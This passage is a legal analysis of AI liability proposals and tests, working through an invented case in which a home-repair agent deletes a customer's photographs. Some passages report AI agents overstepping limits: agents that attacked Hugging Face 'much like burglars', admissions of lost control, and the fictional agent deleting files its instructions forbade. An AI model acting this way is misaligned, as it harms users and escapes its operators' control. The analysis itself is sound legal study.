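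The developer's knowledge matters most in failure-to-warn claims. The claimant must prove that, when the product left the developer's control, the developer knew of the risk or reasonably should have foreseen it given the science of the time. Published weights leave the developer's control on the day of release. A hosted model arguably never does, so a court might consider everything the developer learned while running it. This would be sensible, but the bill does not specify how the rule applies to hosted products.

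The bill covers financial and reputational injury, which the EU's Product Liability Directive leaves out, so a builder could have a claim if a chatbot falsely accused them of fraud. But only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general may sue, even though the main section headings mention harm to businesses. A company like Hugging Face would probably have to persuade an attorney general to act.

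A deployer would be liable as a developer if it caused the harm by substantially modifying the system or by intentionally misusing it, contrary to its intended use. The care home that let an agent change residents' medication against the vendor's instructions would probably be liable for misuse. A care home that followed the instructions but supervised the agent badly would not. A resident could still sue it under state negligence law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

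### Fine-tuners under the AI LEAD Act

A modification is substantial under the AI LEAD Act only if it is deliberate, the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it, and it changes the system's purpose, function, design or intended use. The amount of computing power used to make the modification is irrelevant.

The condition about anticipation could produce strange results for open-weight models. Developers know that some people will remove a published model's safeguards, so a court could conclude that they anticipated the removal. It would then not be a substantial modification, and the person who did it would not become liable as a developer. This argument would get stronger as removing safeguards became more common. Someone who removed them in order to hurt people might still be liable for intentional misuse.

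The bill's definition of a developer may avoid this result. It covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system, and the bill defines "design" to include fine-tuning. A fine-tuner could therefore count as a developer whether or not its changes were substantial. That would be fairer to the original developer, but it would make the test for substantial modification largely redundant. Congress would need to clarify which reading it intended.

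The original developer would escape strict liability only for harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification. If a fine-tuner made an existing flaw worse, the developer could still be liable.

### When the developer cannot pay

The AI LEAD Act allows a court to hold the deployer liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent, is outside the court's jurisdiction, or otherwise cannot be made to answer for the harm.

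Suppose a clinic uses a foreign developer's model exactly as intended, and a defect in the model causes a patient $200,000 in losses. If the developer is solvent and a party to the case, the court would have to dismiss the clinic at the clinic's request. If the developer cannot be reached, the clinic may owe the full $200,000. It could then seek repayment and legal costs from the developer, but would probably recover nothing.

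The clinic did not know about the defect and could not have corrected it, so neither the knowledge test nor the control test justifies making it pay. The best justification is that the clinic, not the patient, chose the supplier. This rule would encourage deployers to check whether a developer could pay a judgment. It would also make them wary of small developers and of open models with anonymous authors, however safe the models were.

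Before offering their systems in the United States, foreign developers would have to appoint someone there to receive legal papers. This would make them easier to sue, but it might not make it easier to collect damages from them.

The bill is less clear when the developer and deployer both contributed to the harm. Each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally makes each defendant liable for the whole sum. If a court read "portion" to mean that each company owes only its own share, the victim would lose the share of any company that could not pay.

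The bill would bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability through contracts with deployers, and would bar both developers and deployers from doing so through terms and conditions. It would also apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. Defendants would probably challenge that in court.

### The RISE Act

Senator Lummis's bill *S. 2081* (2025) would give AI developers immunity from civil liability when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client and the product makes an error. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model specification and a model card, which describes the product's training data, testing and limitations, before deployment. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and suitable uses.

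The developer could remove trade secrets from the specification only if the secrets were unrelated to safety and it gave a written reason for each removal. It would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct.

The reasoning is that professionals already have a duty to understand their tools. If a developer discloses that its AI legal assistant invents court cases, a lawyer who files an invented case is the obvious person to blame, because the lawyer was warned and could have prevented the harm with a simple check.

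The argument is weaker when the warning does not help the professional act. A radiologist may read that a product misses 2% of small tumours, but cannot tell which scans contain the missed tumours. Rereading every scan would remove much of the reason for buying the product. The developer may then have passed on its knowledge without giving the radiologist any useful control.

If the professional is uninsured and bankrupt, the client cannot collect from an immune developer. The bill would override state claims that conflict with the immunity, except those based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional services. It would not affect most victims of autonomous agents, because the immunity applies only when a professional is serving a client.

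### Proposals without fault

Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (7 October 2026) that Representative Lori Trahan was releasing draft legislation, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Victims would not have to prove what the developer knew, so the proposal would help people in the situation Weil describes.

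The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, wants strict liability only for disasters. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defines these as events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, cause $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. Harm over any 12-month period can be added together. The July attacks on Hugging Face would not qualify under this definition.

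The model bill covers only general-purpose models that are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It exempts deployers, integrators, universities and users from this liability. Its supporters argue that companies further down the chain cannot properly test or fix the underlying model, yet developers use contracts to shift liability to them. The bill would void contracts that require others to cover a frontier developer's losses.

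A complete exemption for deployers seems too generous. A power company that connects an agent to its control systems without an approval step has made a choice the developer may not know about. Under the proposal, victims could still sue the power company for negligence, but they would have to prove fault.

A developer that published its weights would be strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe caused by a deployment or modified version in the next five years. The foreseeability requirement brings back part of the knowledge test, because a developer could argue that it could not have foreseen a particular fine-tune. A court would then have to decide how specific the foresight must be. Developers would at least know when their exposure ends, because the five-year limit is fixed.

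If several frontier developers contributed to the model, each would owe the victims the whole sum. This would not help the victims if only one developer was involved and the damage exceeded its assets. The institute argues that some disasters would be too large for an insurer to cover, and the same could be true of a developer. Strict liability also deters less once the damage exceeds what a developer can pay, because a company that can pay at most $20 billion loses no more from a $200 billion disaster than from a $20 billion one.

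The table compares the five proposals. For the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, it relies on press accounts.

| Proposal | Liable party and mental state | Control element | Fine-tuners and open weights | If one party is insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operator: knowing or perhaps reckless. Developer: knew or should have known of hacking ability | Reasonable safeguards | No separate rule reported | No rule reported |
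| AI LEAD Act | Developer: negligent, or strictly liable for dangerous defects. Deployer: deliberate modification or intentional misuse | State of the product when it left the developer's control | Unanticipated changes of purpose or function count; no separate rule for open weights | Deployer can stand in for developer |
| RISE Act | Developer: immune unless reckless or wilful, if it made the required disclosures | Professional judgement between the product and the client | No separate rule in the immunity provisions | Client cannot turn to an immune developer |
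| CLAIM Act | Developer: liable despite reasonable care | None reported | No separate rule reported | No rule reported |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Frontier developer: strictly liable for catastrophes | Training or controlling a frontier model | Five years' liability for published weights and modified versions | Other frontier developers in the chain owe the whole sum |

### Objections to wider liability

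Critics of these proposals mostly worry about economic competition. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. At the September hearing, the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company wanted to work on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but did not endorse Hawley's bill.

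*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, makes a more precise objection to strict liability. It defends negligence partly because negligence takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose a model brings society $10 million in benefits, of which its developer earns $1 million, and causes $2 million in harm despite reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $1 million by releasing the model and might not release it, even though society would be $8 million better off. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing.

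This objection applies especially to open weights, because a developer that gives its model away earns little from others' use of it. But under negligence, the victims would bear the $2 million themselves. A public compensation fund could avoid both problems, though taxpayers or the industry would have to finance it.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to strengthen negligence law by sometimes compensating economic or emotional injury when a model's behavior closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Courts should also let a claimant take a case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model does something that closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong.

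These changes would help Hugging Face more than most of the five proposals would, because the OpenAI agents that attacked it behaved much like burglars and any losses were probably financial. They would also support the administration's view that existing law can adapt. But courts may take years to adopt them or never adopt them, and judges in different states may disagree.

### The incentive not to investigate

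A knowledge test can reward a developer for not looking for problems, and the RISE Act is the most open to this criticism. It requires developers to disclose "known" limitations and to update their documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious failure mode. If thorough testing shows that a medical assistant confuses two medicines, its developer must warn doctors within 30 days or risk losing immunity for the resulting harm. A competitor that never ran the test has nothing to report and may keep its immunity, unless a court finds its ignorance reckless.

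The model card limits this advantage because the developer must describe in it how they tested the product. But the bill requires the description to be only as rigorous as those of industry peers, so if the whole industry tests too little, each company can still meet that standard.

The AI LEAD Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act both extend liability to risks a developer should have known about, so ignorance would not be a complete defence. It may still help in practice, because a claimant can use an internal report that describes a danger, but has to prove what an investigation would have found if the developer never investigated. In *Garcia*, the court treated Google's research on its own models as a reason to think Google might have known about the chatbot's defects.

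Strict liability should reduce the problem, because a developer that must pay for harm regardless of fault has a good reason to find cheap ways to prevent it. But Ramakrishnan argues that no change to the liability rules can solve it completely. Even under strict liability, a developer's own research may help a claimant prove that the model caused the harm, or persuade a jury to award punitive damages. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models.

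One reply is that developers have other reasons to investigate, including keeping their customers' trust. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and disclosed further cases, but it began the search only after OpenAI's incident had become public. California's lawsuit also supports Ramakrishnan's concern, since the state uses OpenAI's admissions of lost control against the company and alleges that it has withheld the details.

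A court could also treat the failure to run standard tests as carelessness, and presume that the developer knew what those tests would have shown. This would remove the advantage of skipping a known test, but it would do less to encourage research into dangers that no test covers yet, the research Ramakrishnan most worries about losing.

Congress could protect research into those dangers. Since 2005, federal law has kept certain hospital safety reports out of most lawsuits, while patients can still obtain their medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's safety studies if the developer promptly gave them to a regulator. The rule would disadvantage claimants like Megan Garcia, who relied on Google's internal warnings. Limiting the protection to developers that acted on their findings would reduce that disadvantage.

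Ramakrishnan proposes supplementing liability with regulation in advance, in which a government body or independent experts would make sure that developers investigate and reduce risks. Finding risks would then no longer depend on a company's willingness to create evidence against itself. The administration's approach does not go that far. Eastland reports that a White House task force has warned developers to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences, but developers can disclose only the incidents they have found.

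A separate bill from Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal comes closer to Ramakrishnan's remedy. According to Roll Call, the Department of Energy would run a programme to test advanced AI and evaluate risks such as loss of control. Once the department had given a developer the test results, the developer could no longer claim not to have known about the dangers they revealed.

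## One supply chain worked through under each test

Courts and legislators combine knowledge, control and strict liability in different ways. To make the differences easier to see, this section applies each test to the same invented supply chain.

Company A trains a general-purpose model and publishes its weights to attract customers to its paid services. A warns in the documentation that the model sometimes does things its instructions forbid. Company B fine-tunes the model to repair faults on home computers. This takes a thousandth of the computing power that would normally lead the European Commission to treat B as the model's provider. Company C builds B's model into an agent, runs the agent on its own servers and sells it to households under its own name. The agent can delete any file on a customer's computer without asking first.

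In 2027 a customer in the EU asks the agent to free disk space. C's instructions limit the agent to deleting temporary files, but it also deletes a folder of family photographs that the customer has not backed up. A specialist charges €4,000 to reconstruct them.

The customer might sue C for breach of contract, but that claim would not help compare the tests. Some of the tests come from hosting or copyright law, which would not govern this loss, so the results show only how each test would divide responsibility if a court applied it here.

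### Six tests on the same facts

Nobody knew that the agent was about to delete the photographs, so no company had actual knowledge in the sense used for the EU hosting exemption. A notice from the customer would come too late. If a court accepted that knowing about a tendency was enough, company A would be the easiest to hold liable, because it wrote the tendency down.

Under a constructive knowledge test, responsibility would fall mainly on C. A's documentation clearly warned of the danger, and C also knew that its agent could delete anything without approval. B could have tested whether its version respected limits on files, and it would have a weaker defence if it had not passed A's warning on to C. A knew about the tendency too, but it can argue that it warned the companies able to act.

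No company would be liable under the intent test from *Cox v. Sony*, because none of them encouraged anyone to destroy files or designed a product for that purpose.

C controlled the output because it ran the model and could have blocked the command. A and B influenced how likely such a command was, but neither could see or stop it. The broader idea of control in *Coyote System* would cover all three companies.

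C alone controlled the permissions. The answer would be less clear if C had offered a confirmation step and the customer had switched it off.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Liability for defective products* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable. C is the manufacturer of the agent because it sells the agent under its own name, and A's warning does not protect it. A and B may also be liable as makers of a defective component. They can argue that the defect lay in C's design, which had no confirmation step, but a model that ignores an explicit limit seems defective in itself. The customer can claim because the photographs were private. If the folder had also held invoices from a part-time business, the directive would not cover their loss.

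| Test | A (developer) | B (fine-tuner) | C (deployer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | No | No | No |
| Constructive knowledge | Probably not, because it warned others | Perhaps | Yes |
| Intent | No | No | No |
| Control over output | No | No | Yes |
| Control over permissions | No | No | Yes |
| Strict liability for the maker | If the model was already defective | If its version was defective | Yes |

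### Changing one fact at a time

If A had found the tendency in its own tests but left it out of the documentation, A would become the main defendant under constructive knowledge. C's position would improve only partly, because anyone who lets software delete every file should expect a mistake eventually. The result under both control tests would stay the same, even though C can hardly guard against a danger it has not heard of. Under strict liability, the customer could still sue C, but C would have a better argument for recovering the money from A.

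If A instead served the model from its own servers, it could filter a command before the agent carried it out, so it would share control over the output with C. C would still control the permissions. But A would see only an instruction to delete a folder, while C would know what the customer had asked for. A would also lose the directive's defence for defects that appear after release, because it could still update the model.

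In the third variation, B's training caused the fault. The original model ignored limits on files in 2 of 1,000 test tasks, and B's version ignored them in 60. B should have tested for this, so it would probably have constructive knowledge. It might also count as a manufacturer under the directive because it substantially modified the model. But B would not be a provider under the compute threshold, and only C would still be responsible under the permissions test.

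Finally, suppose three earlier customers had told C that the agent deleted private folders, and C ignored them. C would clearly have constructive knowledge. It is harder to decide whether C had actual knowledge, because C knew about three past deletions but not the fourth. The reports should probably be enough, because they identified a specific fault in a product that C could switch off. C would still not be liable under the intent test, just as Cox was not. If C never forwarded the reports, A and B would know no more than before.

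The test of control over permissions produces the same result in every version. That makes it predictable, but A faces no consequences for its silence, nor B for its poor training.

### The cheapest preventer

Economists often favour a different rule, under which whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost is liable for it. Feng notes in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs* that lawyers already describe hosts as "cheapest cost avoiders". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) applies the idea to AI supply chains.

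Suppose C can add a confirmation step for €300, while A would have to spend €50,000 to retrain its model to stay within limits. If either precaution would prevent every deletion and C is the only company using the model, C should act. But A's retraining would protect the customers of every deployer, whereas each deployer would need its own confirmation step. Retraining therefore becomes cheaper overall once there are 167 deployers. With 1,000 deployers, the confirmation steps would cost €300,000 in total, compared with €50,000 for retraining.

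Neither precaution would work perfectly. Some customers would approve a deletion without reading the message, and retraining might fix only part of the problem. Suppose each deployer has a one-in-ten chance of causing a €4,000 loss over the life of its product, an expected loss of €400. Suppose also that confirmation prevents 90% of these losses and retraining prevents half.

| Situation | Net saving if every deployer adds confirmation | Net saving if A retrains |
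|---|---|---|
| 1 deployer | €60 | −€49,800 |
| 100 deployers | €6,000 | −€30,000 |
| 1,000 deployers | €60,000 | €150,000 |
| 1,000 deployers, of which 400 install the new weights | €60,000 | €30,000 |

As the number of deployers grows, the best party to answer for the harm changes from the deployers to A. It changes back to the deployers if A retrains the model only after release and most deployers keep their old copies. The same €50,000 therefore prevents much more harm if it is spent before release.

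The main difficulty with the rule is that a court would need to know how many companies use the model and how well each precaution works. C has no reason to know how many companies use it, and A may have only a count of downloads. C's €300 protects all its customers, so with 50 customers it comes to €6 each. A back-up drive would cost each customer perhaps €60, so the customer is probably not the cheapest preventer.

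Even if a court chooses the right company, that company may not take the precaution. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that deployers check too little when they bear only part of the losses they cause. In the example, confirmation prevents €360 of expected losses per deployer. If only half the victims claim, C saves €180 by spending €300, so it has no financial reason to add the step. The step is worthwhile for C only if it expects to pay for at least 83% of the losses. The paper's remedies include strict liability, compulsory insurance and requirements to keep audit trails.

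Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that supplies several competing companies. The provider's safety training helps all of them, but the provider may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. Retraining would cost developer A €50,000 and save each of the 1,000 deployers €200 on average, or €200,000 in total. If A could raise its fees by only €40 per deployer, it would earn just €40,000 from retraining and so would not do it.

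Making A liable might change this less than expected. In an extension of the model, Tsoy finds that making the provider liable has a similar result, because the companies negotiate fees and can shift the cost between them. This argument does not fit A's published weights well, since A charges nothing for access and cannot recover the cost through fees. Liability could therefore affect A more strongly, though it might also lead A to stop publishing.

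Darapaneni and colleagues also warn that a company able to prevent harm may invest too little in doing so if it faces no liability. That is a reason not to put all the liability on one company, even the one that can prevent harm at the lowest cost.

### Joint liability and a later division of shares

Under joint and several liability, the customer can claim the full €4,000 from any liable company without knowing how many others use A's model. If C pays the full amount and a court later assigns 60% of the responsibility to C, 30% to A and 10% to B, C can reclaim €1,200 from A and €400 from B.

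C might not seek recourse for a loss this small, because an expert comparison of the original and fine-tuned models could cost more than the €1,600 it could reclaim. The whole loss would then stay with whichever company the customer chose to sue. Recourse makes more sense if C has paid many customers for the same fault. With 50 similar losses, C could reclaim €80,000.

In 2020, the European Parliament proposed joint liability for operators of AI systems, but the proposal did not become law. It included "backend" operators, companies that continuously define a system's features and provide essential support. A would probably have counted if it hosted the model, but not if it only published the weights. For systems outside the high-risk category, the proposal presumed the operator was at fault. C would have had to prove it chose a suitable system and monitored it carefully, which would be difficult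 without a confirmation step.

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the Parliament, instead recommends a single responsible operator for high-risk systems. The operator would be the company that controls the system and benefits economically from it, and it could then seek repayment from others in the supply chain. C's agent is probably not high-risk, but the same principle would make C pay first. This is simpler for the customer than choosing between three defendants, but worse if C is bankrupt, because joint liability would let the customer claim from A. Bertolini expects operators to manage such costs through insurance, so the proposal depends partly on whether C is insured.

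Some US states use a compromise in which only a defendant with most of the fault can owe the whole sum. In the example, C could owe €4,000, but A would never owe more than €1,200. If C were bankrupt, the customer would recover at most €1,600. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides fault between developers and deployers in proportion to their responsibility, but it applies only to discrimination claims. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes these rules and reports a test of how people divide the fault.

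Researchers asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, one of which involved lost data. At first, participants could assign fault to the AI system, and 36% did. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally bear fault and asked participants to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the instances where participants had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user.

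Online participants who read short descriptions may behave differently from a jury that hears evidence and deliberates. Still, the result is worrying for the customer, who is both the user and the victim. If a court assigned the customer 20% of the fault for having no back-up, compensation would usually fall by €800. In the few US states that bar any claimant who is partly at fault, the customer would receive nothing.

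Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Under that rule, if blame shifts to a separate user who cannot pay, the victim could collect that user's share from the deployer. The rule would not help the customer here, because joint liability covers only the defendants' shares.

### Duties that depend on a company's role

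A court could give each type of company different duties instead of applying one test to all of them. Feng proposes this for copyright and personality rights under German law, where the duties would depend on how far a company can monitor and filter output. Companies that offer AI systems to the public would have to act once notified of a specific infringement, and then filter out similar output. If their service carried a particularly high risk, they would also have to search for problems themselves. Feng's example of such a service is a platform like the one in the Hangzhou Ultraman case.

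Feng would exempt developers that publish open models or supply them only to businesses. These developers would not have to act on specific infringements or install output filters, even after receiving a notice. Feng argues that business customers decide how to use the model, know the rules in their field and can protect themselves through contracts. But a developer that also ran a public chatbot would have the ordinary duties for that chatbot.

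If this approach were applied by analogy to the lost photographs, A would have no duty to respond to reports about C's agent. C would have to act on the three reports, and might also have to look for faults before anyone reported them, because unrestricted deletion is so risky. This division of duties is sensible for downloaded weights.

The exemption is harder to defend if A hosts the model, because A could then filter commands for all its business customers and might be able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Feng's own principle that greater control should bring stricter duties seems to count against a complete exemption for hosted models. A narrower exemption would excuse A from judging individual deletions but require it to correct a fault that several deployers had reported.

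Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, divides responsibility by layers of human intention. The layers are choosing the goal a model learns to pursue, training it, deploying it, instructing it as a user and monitoring it for harm afterwards. For each layer, a court would decide whether the choice belonged to a particular company, whether it foreseeably contributed to the harm and how large that company's share of responsibility should be. A company's responsibility increases with how specific its intention was about the output.

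Hilbert compares a model to a die whose maker chooses the number of sides but not the result of a throw. If a rare sequence of throws is dangerous, a clear warning may shift responsibility to the person who throws the die. Similarly, a warning from A would shift much of the responsibility to C. If A stayed silent, that responsibility would remain with A. B would answer for its training choices. C would answer for the permissions and, if it ignored the three reports, for failing to watch for harm.

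This approach gives a more convincing result across the variations than either control test. But "intention" has a much weaker meaning here than in *Cox*. Every company in the chain intended to do something, so intention does not distinguish them, and the result depends mostly on foreseeability. The approach is close to applying negligence to each layer in turn.

Hilbert accepts that proving each company's share is difficult when one supplies data, another trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. One suggested remedy borrows from US law on polluted land, where each contributor is liable for its share and has to prove that it should pay less. A, B and C would then have to produce evidence about their own work, which is fair because the customer has almost no such evidence.

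### The evidence each test needs

| Test | Useful records | Who usually has them |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Dated notices, support messages, replies | C; customers who kept copies |
| Constructive knowledge | Model documentation, test results, earlier incident reports | A and B for their own tests; C for complaints |
| Intent | Advertising, internal messages, design plans | Mostly the company accused |
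| Control over output | Request logs, filter settings, hosting contracts | C, or A as well if it hosts the model |
| Control over permissions | Access settings, standing instructions, record of approvals | C; partly the customer's computer |
| Strict liability | Proof of the loss, action log, version and update history | Customer for the loss; companies for the rest |

The customer can prove the loss and perhaps what the agent was asked to do, but little else. C's log should show the deletion command and whether anyone approved it, provided the agent could not alter the log.

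A copy of A's documentation from the day C built the agent is important evidence of what C should have known. Model hubs that keep old versions of their pages may be able to supply it. If A concealed the tendency, the proof is in A's internal tests. The directive's disclosure rules cover defendants but leave evidence from third parties to national law. A customer who sues only C may therefore be unable to obtain those tests, which could be reason enough to add A as a defendant.

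*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register of which company controls each layer of a system. This would help the customer find A and B, whose names may not appear on C's product. It would not show what happened on the day of the deletion, or whether B's training had made the model worse. An expert would need both versions of the model to assess the effect of B's training.

The exact version also matters because the directive's recitals allow a court to find a product defective without examining it if another from the same production series has already proved defective. If one of the three earlier customers had won a case over the same version of the agent, the fourth might not have to prove the defect.

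Companies may also have to keep records for a long time. Under the directive, a victim has three years to sue from when they learned, or reasonably should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the responsible company. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market. Few companies will want to store every agent's logs for that long, and privacy law may prohibit it.

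Even when the records exist, the defendant may prepare the evidence the court sees. According to the directive's recitals, the evidence a company has to disclose can include new documents it compiles from its records. A customer with a €4,000 claim could hardly afford to check such documents.

C may also have kept no log. Under the directive, a court presumes a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires, but the law may not require it for a home-computer agent. The presumption against a company that withholds evidence may not help the customer either, because C cannot disclose a log it never made. The customer would then have to argue that deleting family photographs during a clean-up of temporary files is an obvious malfunction, or that the case is too complex to prove in the ordinary way. Either argument could succeed against C, but without a log C would find it much harder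 to show that A or B should share the cost.
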